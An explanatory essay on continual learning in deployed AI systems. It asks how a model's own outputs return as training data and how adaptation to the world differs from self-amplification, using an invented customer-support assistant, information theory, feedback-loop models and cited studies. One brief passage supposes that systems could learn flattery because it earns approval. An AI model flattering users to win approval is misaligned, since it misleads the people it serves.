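# Continual learning in deployed AI systems: telling adaptation to the world from amplification of the model's own outputs

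## How do a deployed system's outputs get back into what it learns from?

Continual learning means repeatedly updating an AI system after its release, using data that its operator gathers while people use it. An update may change the model itself or a store of notes that the model reads. A system in use writes text, ranks products and influences people's decisions, so part of the data the operator gathers was produced or influenced by the system. Self-consumption is learning from data that the system or an earlier version of it produced. An update can follow new evidence about the world, which is adaptation, or it can strengthen the system's existing tendencies beyond what outside evidence supports, which is amplification. Operators want adaptation, but a training run that amplifies these tendencies can look just as successful.

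### Training, updating and remembering

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program gives the model an input, measures how far its prediction is from a target (the output it should have produced), and shifts the weights slightly to make the target more probable. Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of a target. The model produces an output, a person or a program grades it, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

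To generate text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The software draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, a process called sampling. Two samples for the same question can differ, but phrasings to which the model assigns higher probability appear more often, so a collection of sampled text reflects the model's probabilities.

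Most developers stop training there. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalistic account of the field, explains that developers freeze the weights of a frontier model at release, and that a user who praises an answer in a chat changes nothing in them. There are exceptions, such as the code editor Cursor, whose developer trains on live use. An operator who wants a system to go on learning can choose among several methods:

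- Periodic retraining: the operator collects data for a week or a quarter, trains a new version and tests it before release.
- Online updates: the weights change after each interaction or small batch, which leaves little time for testing.
- Test-time training: the weights change while the system is working on the input in front of it. Some versions discard the change before the next input. Google's Titans design keeps the main model frozen and lets a small memory module beside it update its own weights when something unexpected arrives.
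- Stored memory: the weights stay fixed, and the software saves notes from past conversations in a database and places the relevant ones in the model's context, the text it reads before answering.

### Why operators want it, and whether they need it

The simplest reason to update a deployed model is that the world changes. In customer support, for example, products and policies change all the time. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer support system at Airbnb and cites a benchmark on which static models lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on news questions within a few years, even when they could look documents up. Conditions also change in factories, where keeping all the old sensor data and retraining from scratch is often infeasible. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied five years of Bosch data covering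 25 product configurations and found that continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives tested.

The need for continual learning is more contested for general-purpose language models. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues for updating a model's weights rather than relying on its context alone. He is answering the sceptical argument that if a new employee takes six months to become useful, a model could perhaps hold those six months in its context and never change its weights. Patel replies that the most valuable information appears only in deployment: what goes on inside an organisation, what people there use the model for, and which mistakes it makes. He says nobody can simulate a court case or a young business thousands of times in a data centre. He also doubts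 that a context can grow forever, and thinks that compressing experience into weights helps a model to generalise. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed go further in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, arguing that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations always need updating. They have founded a company on that premise, so they are not neutral.

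The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* holds that context plus memory can substitute for weight updates for most practical purposes. Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted in *Transformer*, similarly says that further scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning on the job. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen says he thinks continual learning matters a great deal but is "not obviously a necessary feature" for any particular goal.

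*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight update methods on the same sequences of tasks, all starting from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. One method, which only rewrites the model's instructions, gained almost 40% on financial questions and then lost nearly all of that gain after the next stage, on biology. Reinforcement learning worked best for facts that had changed on Wikipedia, though noisy rewards disrupted it. Overall, prompt-based methods alone fell short in most of the conditions tested. This is direct but only moderate evidence against the sceptics, because a larger model may make better use of its context, and because a written playbook and retrained weights both beat the untouched model on tasks where an agent acts inside web applications.

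Updating also causes problems unrelated to self-consumption. Training on new material can overwrite old abilities (catastrophic forgetting). Transformer presents this as a stubborn obstacle. Lampinen points out that developers already train large models in several very different stages, which could not work if forgetting were still severe, and his argument seems stronger for models of that size. Hostile users could also teach a model bad behaviour if every comment changed its weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies the main drawback as "loss of certification". The benchmark report, safety review and outside sign-off all refer to one fixed set of weights, so after an update they describe a model that is no longer in service.

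This dispute is partly about the definition of continual learning. Patel counts only changes to the weights, while Lampinen's broader definition, a system that keeps improving throughout its existence, can include stored notes. The broader definition fits the question here better, because a model that reads a note it wrote last week is also taking in its own output.

### A support assistant

In an invented example, a company uses an assistant to draft 1,000 replies a week to customers' messages. Staff read every draft before sending a reply. Each weekend the company retrains the assistant on that week's messages, using the replies staff sent as the targets.

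| What staff do with the draft | Replies a week | What the assistant then trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Send it unedited | 700 | Its own text, word for word |
| Edit it | 200 | Its own text with human changes |
| Replace it | 100 | Text that a person wrote |

So 70% of the targets are sentences that the assistant had already produced, and people wrote only 10% entirely themselves. Customers send new messages every week, but 700 of them are paired with answers that aren't new. Suppose the company cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, and the assistant keeps drafting replies with the old period. Staff corrections add the new rule to the training data, but any draft sent unchanged adds the old rule as a target, and nothing in the log marks it as a mistake.

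Airbnb's real system collects much more than a log of sent replies. In the pilot that Zhao and colleagues report, 40 support agents annotated more than 5,000 cases. They compared two drafts, recorded whether they had adopted one and why, judged whether the documents behind the draft were relevant, and flagged missing knowledge. The company went from updating its models every three months to every week. Training on these annotations raised the share of relevant documents among the top 75 retrieved from 63.4% to 70.8%, compared with 67.0% for training on the older, offline annotations. The model could not have supplied the flags for missing knowledge itself. A log of sent replies captures such information only when someone rewrites the draft.

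### Four routes back

The invented company retrains on its assistant's text directly, which is the most visible way for outputs to return. There are four in all, and only the first requires anyone to copy an output into a training set as a target:

- Outputs become training targets. Programmers save functions that a coding assistant wrote in their company's codebase, and the next version of the assistant trains on that codebase.
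- Someone selects or scores outputs, and the choice becomes the training signal. A chatbot shows two answers side by side, and its developer trains the next version towards the answers that users picked.
- People react to an output and so change the outcome. A maintenance model predicts that a machine will fail, mechanics replace the part, and the failure never happens.
- The model's decisions determine which outcomes anyone records. A bank lends only to applicants whom its model approves, so it never finds out whether the others would have repaid.

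All four can operate in the support assistant at once. The 700 unedited replies serve as training targets. Staff select the training data, since the 100 drafts they throw away are left out of it. Customers react to the replies. If the assistant keeps telling people to restart their router, some will try that before writing, and next week's messages will describe different faults. The records are also incomplete. The company may learn whether the reply it sent solved the problem, but not how another reply would have done, and in 700 of the 1,000 cases nobody records what an employee would have written without a draft.

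Selection can happen without a rating button, because users react to outputs in ordinary conversation. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) divides a logged interaction into the user's task *x*, the model's response *y* and the user's next message *u*. The next message may contain a correction, but it may also give no reliable basis for a lasting change, or one that holds only for some tasks. Someone who writes "shorter, please" could mean this answer or every answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) nonetheless trains on such follow-ups from real conversations, with no separate ratings. A model can often improve its response once the follow-up is in its context, so the method trains the model on its own behaviour with that context. The paper reports gains on standard benchmarks without loss of other abilities. The training signal comes partly from the user,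 who writes the follow-up, and partly from the model, which infers what the follow-up implies.

Reaction and recording are easier to overlook because the training data may contain none of the model's own text or choices. The bank's file holds real repayments by real borrowers, but the model influenced which borrowers are in it.

### The slower route through the public web

Outputs can also come back when the product has no connection to its training pipeline. People publish text that a model wrote, and months or years later a developer collects it from the web for training, usually with no record of what produced it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one in four crawlable pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the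 previous two years. These figures depend on a statistical correction of an automatic detector's results, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact level.

Much of that text comes from other companies' models, so this route differs from an assistant retraining on its own replies. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Others' Outputs?*, found that models can learn concepts from one another that were missing from their original training data, but can also become more alike on the tasks they share. A model that trains on its own output has no other model to learn new concepts from, and *Learning through Discernment* (2026) notes that this practice can degrade a model over generations, an effect known as model collapse.

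Google's translation researchers encountered this route long before chatbots. They trained translation systems on web pages that existed in two languages, and free translation tools were producing many such pages. Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011), in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, warned that a system trained on them would end up "reinforcing the errors committed by earlier versions of the algorithm". They searched their collected pages for the code of translation plug-ins. Among languages paired with English, the share of material from pages with plug-ins was highest for Tagalog (50.6%), Hindi (44.5%) and Galician (41.9%). The true shares may have been higher, because the count would miss any translation that someone had pasted in by hand.

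Their remedy was to mark the system's translations so that Google could recognise them later and leave them out of training. A translation system produces many candidate translations for a sentence, and several are often about equally good. A secret function turns each candidate into a string of ones and zeros that is effectively random, and the system favours a candidate whose string has an unusual number of ones. To a reader it is an ordinary translation. When the company later collects a document, it computes the strings again. Text from elsewhere should give about half ones. For *n* digits of which *x* are ones, the test calculates how often a fair coin would do at least as well:

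$$p = \sum_{i=x}^{n} \binom{n}{i} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

If *p* falls below 0.05, the company treats the document as its own output. With 1,000 digits, that means 527 ones or more.

Across several language pairs, the method recognised over 80% of the marked text, wrongly flagged between 5% and 8% of other text, and lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 0.2%. To help the mark survive small edits, Venugopal and colleagues switched from hashing whole sentences to hashing runs of three to five words, but this reduced recognition of French from 85% to 77%. A filter of this kind also catches only the company's own translations, not a competitor's.

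Four years later, another Google group described the problem for machine learning products in general. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) listed feedback loops among the maintenance problems that build up unnoticed in working systems. In a direct loop, a model influences which data it is later trained on, as the bank's model does. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the world. One system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. Improving the first changes what visitors click, and those clicks feed the second. The two systems can also belong to different companies. For example, trading models at two investment firms can affect each other through the prices they both move.

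Sculley and colleagues add that loops are harder to detect when they work gradually, as they may when an operator rarely updates its models. Infrequent retraining therefore doesn't protect against loops by itself. They suggest adding some randomness to what the model does, or shielding part of the data from its influence. The support company could shield some of its data by having staff answer 50 of the 1,000 messages each week without seeing a draft.

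## What separates adapting to the world from amplifying one's own outputs?

Having staff answer 50 messages a week without a draft costs the support company time, so it needs to know what is wrong with the replies that did start as drafts. The fact that a model wrote a reply doesn't settle the matter, because the reply may be correct and somebody may have checked it. There are five plausible tests for telling adaptation from amplification:

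- Origin: did the system, or an earlier version of it, produce the data?
- Information: does the data say anything about the world that the model did not already contain?
- Dependence: does the update change the data that later updates will learn from?
- Transfer: does the update improve performance on evidence that the system did not shape?
- Starting point: would two systems that began with different weights end up alike after learning in the same world?

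The tests agree on simple cases. If the assistant made up 1,000 questions, answered them and trained on the answers with nobody reading any of it, none of the five would count the result as adaptation. These cases are harder:

- A busy support employee sends a draft unedited, perhaps without reading it.
- A model writes a mathematical proof, a proof checker (a program that verifies every step) accepts it, and the model trains on it.
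- People pick up a word from a model's writing, and the next version trains on what they write.
- Users slightly prefer shorter answers, and the system learns this again at every update.
- A developer freezes one model and trains another on its text.

| Does the test count it as adaptation? | Origin | Information | Dependence | Transfer | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited reply | No | Barely | No | Not if the draft is out of date | No |
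| Checked proof | No | Yes | No | If new theorems become easier | Not always |
| Adopted word | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the test text | No |
| Weak preference | Yes | Yes | No | Right direction, wrong size | Yes |
| Frozen model's text | If the two models are unrelated | If the frozen model knows more | Yes | If the frozen model is better | Yes |

### Origin

Origin is the easiest test to run, provided the operator keeps records. Google's watermark for translations was an origin test.

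A test based only on the data's origin rejects some very good training data. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) reviews methods in which a model generates candidate answers and an independent program accepts or rejects them. Such methods have reached the silver-medal standard of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The test would treat accepted and rejected proofs alike, because the model wrote both.

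An origin filter also lets the model's influence through when a person wrote the text. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports that language models have affected how people talk. A transcript of that speech has a human author, so the filter would keep it.

Any further training changes a model somewhat, so even when a model has clearly trained on its own outputs, that may not explain how it changed. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) controls for this by training two lines of models from the same starting point, with the same procedure and the same amount of text per round. One line trains on text generated by its previous version, and the other trains on fresh real text. Only the difference between the two lines counts as an effect of self-consumption.

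### Information

The information test asks what the data adds to the model. Let *W* stand for the facts about the world that matter (the refund period, say), *θ* for the model's current weights, and *D* for the new training data. Mutual information, written *I*, measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. The test is then

$$I(W; D \mid \theta) > 0,$$

which means that somebody who already knew everything in the weights could still learn something about the world from the data.

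Samples from the model cannot meet this condition. The weights depend on the world, since earlier training data came from it. But once the weights are fixed, the software needs only those weights and a random number generator to produce a sample. Knowing the true refund period would not help anyone predict which sample comes out, beyond what the weights already tell them. So

$$P(D \mid W, \theta) = P(D \mid \theta),$$

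and therefore

$$I(W; D \mid \theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(D \mid W, \theta)}{P(D \mid \theta)}\right] = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1] = 0.$$

The next version of the model, *θ′*, is a product of the old weights, the samples and some more random numbers. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, states that no processing of data can add information about where the data came from. It gives

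$$I(W; \theta') \le I(W; \theta) + I(W; D \mid \theta) = I(W; \theta).$$

A new model trained only on the old model's outputs can contain at most as much information about the world as the old one. It will usually contain less, because samples are finite and training is imperfect. Li and colleagues call such a loop "information-closed". If an outside signal *S* also shapes the training, the bound rises by *I*(*W*; *S* | *θ*), and the loop becomes "information-open".

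The proof checker supplies such a signal. Its yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, which it reaches only if half of the model's proofs pass. If 99% pass, a verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average, because a pass is easy to predict. Random sampling adds no information, but it gives the checker different proofs to accept or reject.

An employee who reads drafts also acts as a checker. Suppose 80% of drafts are correct and employees always send those. If they stop nine in ten of the wrong drafts, 97.6% of the drafts they send are correct. If they are busy and stop only one in ten, the figure is 81.6%. If they send every draft unread, it stays at 80%, and the fact that a draft was sent gives no evidence that it is correct. The information test is clearly better here, because the origin test treats all three cases the same.

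A support log contains messages written by customers, even when the assistant wrote the replies. From a file of these messages and its own unedited drafts, the assistant can learn which questions people now ask, but almost nothing about how to answer them. An operator who applied the information test to the whole file would get a positive number and might wrongly conclude that the replies were informative too.

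The outside signal must also stay independent of the model's own outputs. Li and colleagues describe a judge model that inferred the standards for a response from the conversation, then assessed whether the response met them. They trained it repeatedly on its own earlier judgements. The responses it judged stayed the same, but it accepted fewer of them each round until it rejected nearly all of them. Each critique looked plausible by itself. They report this from their own unfinished work and give no figures, so it illustrates the argument more than it confirms it.

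One serious objection to relying solely on the data-processing inequality is that it treats every logical consequence of what a learner knows as already known. Whether a proof is valid follows from the axioms, so an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from a proof checker. Real models have limited computing power and do learn from proof checkers. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of what a learner with limited computation can extract from data, and argues that computation can create information in this sense. Li and colleagues' one bit is a similar quantity in practice, since it measures the model's uncertainty about whether its answer will pass.

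The other objection is that the inequality limits what a model knows, and a model may use its knowledge badly. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a self-training method that treats the model's most frequent answer to a question as correct. Accuracy on held-out mathematics problems rose until the fourth round and then fell, so a model can gain for a while from rewards it gives itself. The zero in the derivation is best read as a limit on how far a model can eventually improve, which doesn't rule out improvement in the next round.

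Wang and colleagues also propose a measure of information gain that is easy to confuse with *I*(*W*; *D* | *θ*). They fit a small model to one round's data and measure how much worse it predicts the next round's data. In theory, the result equals the divergence between the two rounds' data plus the change in randomness from one round to the next. Neither quantity depends on how well the data matches the world, so a batch of new and unusual errors would score well. In their experiment, the measure reached zero one round before accuracy peaked, so it is a promising warning of stagnation, but a high value is not evidence of adaptation.

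### Dependence

If each update changes the data for the next one, a small error can grow from one update to the next. In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) removed over 98% of the damage from self-training in two models by having a frozen copy write the training text.

Dependence is much too broad a definition of amplification, though. A model that trains on checked proofs writes different proofs afterwards, and those become its next training data. Almost any useful product changes what its users do next. An operator who refused every update on data the model had influenced would have to stop learning from deployment.

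The test also passes the frozen model's text even when it is wrong. If the frozen model wrongly gives the refund period as 30 days, a model trained on its text will learn the same error without any feedback. But the frozen model cannot become more extreme as its student changes. An operator can therefore use dependence to tell whether an error can grow over many rounds, but not whether a particular update was based on evidence.

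The result of the information test also depends on which model is frozen. If it is a copy of the learner, its samples contain nothing new. A different model trained on other data can supply facts the learner lacks, which is why Li and colleagues count a fixed teacher as an outside signal.

### Transfer

The transfer test evaluates the result of an update, regardless of where the data came from. Training loss, the usual measure of progress during training, cannot distinguish adaptation from amplification. Luo and colleagues copied a model, had both copies process the same generated passage, and kept the resulting update in only one. The updated copy became better at predicting the generated passage and worse at predicting the next human-written one.

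They then compared a transfer test, which keeps an update only if it does not increase the model's error on a separate human-written passage, with an origin test, which discards updates from text labelled as generated. The origin test worked slightly better when every source label was correct. Once they falsified about a fifth of the labels, the transfer test had the lower average error, although the difference was statistically clear only from about 39% false labels. In general, an operator with perfect records of where its text came from can often do without the transfer test, but few operators have such records.

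The origin of the data can't distinguish adaptation from amplification when all the data has the same source. Luo and colleagues had an agent learn from its own actions in a simulated online shop. Its exact success rate was 10.5% when they kept every update and 16.0% when they discarded them all. It rose to 18.5% when they kept only the 10 of 180 blocks of updates that passed a check on task reward.

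The test's weakness is the phrase "evidence that the system did not shape". For the adopted word, an operator could test the new version on recent writing, where people use the word, or on writing from before the first model's release, where they don't. The update improves performance on the recent writing but worsens it on the older writing. Neither choice is wrong, since a company that wants its assistant to understand today's customers should prefer recent text, while a linguist who wants to know how English would have developed on its own should not.

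A transfer test also covers only the cases it includes, so it can miss harm to a rare language or an unusual product. A model can also pass the test because of temporary gains from self-training, which make it better at using what it already knew. Whether those gains count as adaptation depends on the definition, because they are real improvements but do not come from new evidence about the world.

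### Starting point

If one support assistant tends to write long replies and another tends to write short ones, the difference should gradually disappear if both learn from the world, but it will persist if each learns mainly from its own outputs.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives conditions under which the difference disappears. In a simple version, let *f* be how strongly the system favours short replies, and let *s* be the part of users' behaviour that does not depend on the system. Users also repeat back a fraction *β* of whatever the system does. Each update then gives

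$$f_{t+1} = s + \beta f_t.$$

If *β* lies between 0 and 1, each update multiplies the gap between two systems by *β*, and both approach *s*/(1 − *β*).

If users have a true but weak preference, with *s* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.9, a system that begins at 0 reaches 0.99 after 50 updates, and one that begins at 5 reaches 1.02. They pass the starting-point test comfortably. Both have learned the right direction, but they have settled at about ten times the strength of the users' actual preference. That may be harmless when a system only has to rank videos, and Hardt argues that retraining preserves the direction. The error matters a great deal when a system uses the number to decide how much detail to leave out of a reply about medication.

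If the data is all the model's own output, then *s* = 0 and *β* = 1, and the system stays where it began. Hardt finds the same for a language model with unlimited samples and perfect training. So a model that trains only on its own output does not automatically amplify it. Amplification requires something else to push the model further, such as sampling error or people picking the drafts that suit an existing habit.

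Agreement between two systems can also mislead. Two systems that start out different might both learn that flattery earns approval, and end up with the same bad behaviour. Disagreement is inconclusive too, because two models can find different valid proofs of the same theorems, or one may never find the kind of proof that the checker would have rewarded. In the case of the adopted word, the two models would no longer be learning from "the same world", because each would have given its users a different vocabulary.

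### Double counting

The weak preference is hard to classify because users did prefer shorter replies, but the system counted that evidence again each time users repeated its own behaviour back to it. The final strength is the sum 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + …, in which only the first term is the users' own preference and the rest come from counting it again.

Double counting therefore falls between adaptation and amplification. The part of the change that the evidence justifies is adaptation, and the rest is amplification. The information test handles this case poorly because it detects whether there is new information, not how strongly the model updates on it. Li and colleagues note that observing the same question and answer again adds exactly zero information. Ordinary training still makes that answer more probable each time it appears.

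Engineers call this problem data incest in sensor networks, where one sensor's reading can reach another by several paths and look like several readings. Krishnamurthy and Poor (2013) apply the idea to online reviews in *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks*. Someone gives a restaurant a poor rating. A second person reads it, visits the restaurant with that in mind and also rates it poorly. The first person takes the second rating as confirmation and posts another bad review, which results in both bias and overconfidence.

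The arithmetic is simple enough to follow in an invented example. Ana and Ben each eat at a restaurant and publish the odds that its kitchen is poor. The next week each reads both reviews, eats there again and publishes updated odds. Suppose everyone begins with even odds, a bad meal doubles the odds that the kitchen is poor, and a good meal halves them. A newcomer reads all four reviews and multiplies them as if they were independent:

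| Meals | Correct odds | Newcomer's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Four bad meals | 16 to 1 (94%) | 256 to 1 (99.6%) |
| Two bad, then two good | 1 to 1 (50%) | 16 to 1 (94%) |

The newcomer counts each meal from the first week three times, once from the original review and twice through the later ones. In the bottom row, this triple counting turns evenly balanced evidence into near certainty. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) gives the formula for multiplying beliefs this way and marks it "WRONG!"

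The newcomer can correct the error by multiplying the two later reviews and dividing by the two earlier ones, which leaves each meal in the total once. Krishnamurthy and Poor derive weights of this kind from a graph that records whose information reached whom. They also prove that the method can work only if the reader has access to every earlier review that needs a weight. If the site has deleted the first week's reviews, the newcomer cannot undo the double counting. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) adds that random communication delays contribute to the problem, which makes it hard to reconstruct who had seen what.

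Reuse does little harm when everyone keeps exact accounts. Da Col, Rojas and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *On Word-of-Mouth and Private-Prior Sequential Social Learning*, had the collapse of generative models in mind when they studied a chain of estimators. Only the first one observes the world, each later one sees a noisy version of its predecessor's estimate, and the last one's belief becomes everybody's starting belief for the next round. Before passing an estimate on, the software subtracts what its sender already believed. If a sender expected 20 degrees, measured 24 and gave the measurement a weight of one quarter, its estimate is 21. Someone who knows the 20 and the one quarter can recover the 24:

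$$\frac{21 - 0.75 \times 20}{0.25} = 24.$$

With this accounting, the last estimator in the chain did better than it would have if each estimator had kept its own beliefs, though the first did worse. A language model that trains on a support log can't be corrected this way. The log does not record how much of an employee's reply came from the employee and how much from the draft, so the training program cannot subtract the draft's contribution. Language models that exchange messages with each other can have the same problem. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) illustrates how data incest can arise when such agents update their beliefs at different times.

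Evidence can also be lost when people copy one another. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which a person does best to copy the people before them, regardless of their own information. Suppose people choose between two restaurants one after another, each with a private tip that is right 70% of the time. Each can see earlier choices but not earlier tips, and anyone facing evenly balanced evidence follows their own tip. If the first two people choose the same place, the third should follow them even if their own tip favors the other place, because two tips outweigh one. The third choice then reveals nothing about the third person's tip, so the fourth person is in the same position, as is everyone after them.

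In this example the crowd settles on the worse restaurant about 16% of the time. A thousand separate tips would almost certainly have identified the better one, but the crowd's choice depends on only a few of them. A modest piece of public news can therefore reverse that choice, which is how Bikhchandani and colleagues explain why mass behaviour is fragile.

In a cascade, unlike in data incest, nobody counts anything twice. Everyone in the queue reasons correctly, and the harm arises because their private information never enters the record. But a program that trained on the thousand choices as if they were independent opinions would add double counting. Support staff could easily produce both effects. An employee who knows that the assistant learned from hundreds of colleagues may sensibly defer to its draft despite a doubt. The doubt goes unrecorded, and the company's next training run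 counts the reply as further independent support for the draft.

### Sorting the support assistant's replies

The 100 replies that staff wrote themselves are the strongest outside evidence in the week's log. They are not fully independent, because the employee had read the rejected draft and may have kept its structure or assumptions. They may also contain fewer than 100 separate facts. If 40 of them correct the refund period because everybody read the same memo, they provide one new fact, counted 40 times. The repetition helps somewhat in this case, because the new rule has to outweigh many old examples.

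Each of the 200 edited replies combines the model's words with an employee's corrections. Suppose an employee changes "30 days" to "14 days" in a 120-word reply. That change is the kind of outside evidence the company wants. The model wrote the other words, but the employee probably read them too, so leaving them unchanged is weak evidence that they were all right. Training on the whole reply gives every word equal weight as a target.

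Apart from the customers' messages, the 700 replies that staff sent unchanged add only the information in the decision to send them, and how much that is cannot be determined from the log. Suppose that staff changed only drafts that contained an error. The log would be the same whether 310 of the week's 1,000 drafts were wrong, leaving 10 bad replies among the 700, or 600 were wrong, leaving 300.

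It also matters which errors staff miss. Li and colleagues trained successfully with a judge that gave fully consistent verdicts on only 24% of responses when it scored each one 16 times. They explain that its random errors cancelled out, whereas a systematic bias would have accumulated. Tired employees who overlook various small slips make random errors, like that judge. Employees who haven't heard about the new refund period will approve the same mistake every week, and the assistant will become more likely to repeat it. Until the company knows how often its staff approve wrong drafts, and whether they tend to miss the same errors, it has little reason to weight those 700 replies as heavily as text that a person wrote.

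## What happens when a model's own outputs become its training data?

If staff sent all 700 unedited replies without reading them and the company trains on them anyway, the assistant learns only from its own outputs. The result depends on how many replies the company samples, whether it keeps older data, and how much fresh data it adds, meaning new data that the model neither produced nor influenced.

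### Training on samples alone

Hardt found that a model trained only on its own output does not change if it has unlimited samples and training is perfect, because the frequencies in the samples already equal the model's probabilities. Under these conditions, if an assistant answers complaints about dropped connections with "restart the router" 90% of the time and "check the cable" 10% of the time, every later version will do the same.

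Real training sets are finite. Suppose the company trains each version on only ten replies sampled from the previous one. The chance that none of them mentions the cable is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

If none of the ten replies contains the cable answer, a model that fits them exactly gives that answer a probability of zero. It never produces the answer again, so later versions trained on its outputs can't relearn it. A real neural network gives unseen answers a small probability, so the loss is more gradual.

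Larger samples protect common answers much better than rare ones. In 1,000 samples, the cable answer is almost certain to appear, but an answer with a share of 0.1% has about a 37% chance of being missing. Language models have a huge number of rare outputs, so each round is likely to lose some of them.

Answers that survive a round also change in frequency. If many companies ran this process, the average share of the cable answer across all of them would stay at 10%. Within each company, the share would wander up and down until it reached 0% or 100%. About nine in ten assistants would end up never giving the cable answer, and the rest would always give it. With *n* samples per round, the chance that two sampled replies differ shrinks on average by a fraction 1/*n* each round, which is 10% with ten samples and 0.1% with 1,000.

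This drift has no preferred direction, but it is still amplification, because in most of these companies a habit once followed 90% of the time is now followed every time, with no evidence to justify the change.

Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, observed something similar in a small language model. They trained it on logic expressions such as "not (True and False)" because a program can check their truth values exactly. In one test, half of the original expressions were true and half were false. They ran the loop five times for ten generations, and in each generation they trained a new model from scratch on the previous model's output. One run quickly moved to only true expressions, another quickly moved to only false ones, a third drifted slowly towards true, and two stayed balanced. Five runs are too few to estimate how often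 each outcome occurs, but runs with the same starting mix ended at opposite extremes, as random drift predicts.

Sampling is only one source of error. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two more: the model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may fail to find the best fit. These errors may not average out as sampling errors do, because a model that can't represent a pattern will get it wrong in the same way every round.

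### Keeping the old data

The company could instead add each new output to a pool and never delete anything. Suppose the pool starts with ten replies, one about the cable and nine about restarting. The company draws a reply at random, as a model that matched the pool would, and adds a copy to the pool. It repeats this indefinitely. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn.

The cable answer can no longer disappear from the data, because the original reply is always there. Its share still moves, though. If the first copy is a cable reply, the share jumps from 10% to 18%, and otherwise it falls to 9%. Later copies matter less and less as the pool grows, so the share eventually settles. Where it settles is random, with the distribution

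$$\text{final share} \sim \text{Beta}(1, 9), \qquad \text{mean } 0.10, \quad \text{standard deviation} \approx 0.09.$$

The final share is below 1% in about 9% of cases and above 20% in about 13%. If an assistant settled at 25%, its preference for checking cables would have come from the first few draws, since it received no evidence about routers. Its operator would see a stable preference and might assume that customers had taught it this.

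A larger original pool reduces the effect. With 100 cable replies among 1,000, the standard deviation falls to about 0.01. But for an answer that appears once among the 1,000, the standard deviation is about as large as the answer's average share, so chance still largely determines how often rare answers appear.

### Adding fresh data

Fresh data pulls the model back towards the world, and Hardt calculates how quickly. Call the correct distribution of answers *P*\* and the model after *t* rounds *P*<sub>t</sub>. Suppose each training set consists of a share *λ* of samples from the latest model and a share 1 − *λ* of fresh data, with all older data discarded. With unlimited data, the next model matches this mixture:

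$$P_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)P^* + \lambda P_t.$$

Subtracting *P*\* from both sides gives

$$P_{t+1} - P^* = \lambda\,(P_t - P^*),$$

so after *t* rounds the remaining error is *λ*<sup>t</sup> times the original one. With 10% fresh data, *λ* is 0.9 and the error halves in about 6.6 rounds.

Progress is far slower if the company keeps everything. Suppose it adds *r* fresh and *g* generated replies to the pool each round. The model already matches the pool, so the generated replies leave the pool's proportions as they were. Only the fresh ones change them, and they make up *r*/*N*<sub>t+1</sub> of the enlarged pool, where *N*<sub>t+1</sub> is its new size:

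$$P_{t+1} - P^* = \left(1 - \frac{r}{N_{t+1}}\right)(P_t - P^*).$$

The pool grows by *r* + *g* each round, so the fresh replies' share of it shrinks roughly as *r*/((*r* + *g*)*t*). Multiplying the factors for all the rounds gives

$$\prod_{s=1}^{t}\left(1 - \frac{r}{(r+g)s}\right) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{r}{r+g}\ln t\right) = t^{-r/(r+g)},$$

up to a constant. With 10% fresh data the error falls as *t*<sup>−0.1</sup>, and halving it takes 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 times as many rounds.

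Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 refund questions a week after the refund period changes. Staff who know the new rule write 100 of the replies themselves and send the assistant's drafts unread for the other 900. If the company trains only on the latest week's replies, then after seven weeks fewer than half of the assistant's replies give the old period. If it keeps every reply, starting with 1,000 old ones, getting below half takes about 1,500 weeks, or 29 years. Keeping old data limits drift, but it makes the assistant very slow to learn that the world has changed.

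Hardt proves that the model still reaches *P*\* when the share of fresh data declines, provided it declines slowly enough that the shares from all rounds add up to infinity. If the company keeps everything, each share is measured against the whole pool, as *r*/*N*<sub>t+1</sub>. A single batch of fresh data at the start isn't enough, however large it is.

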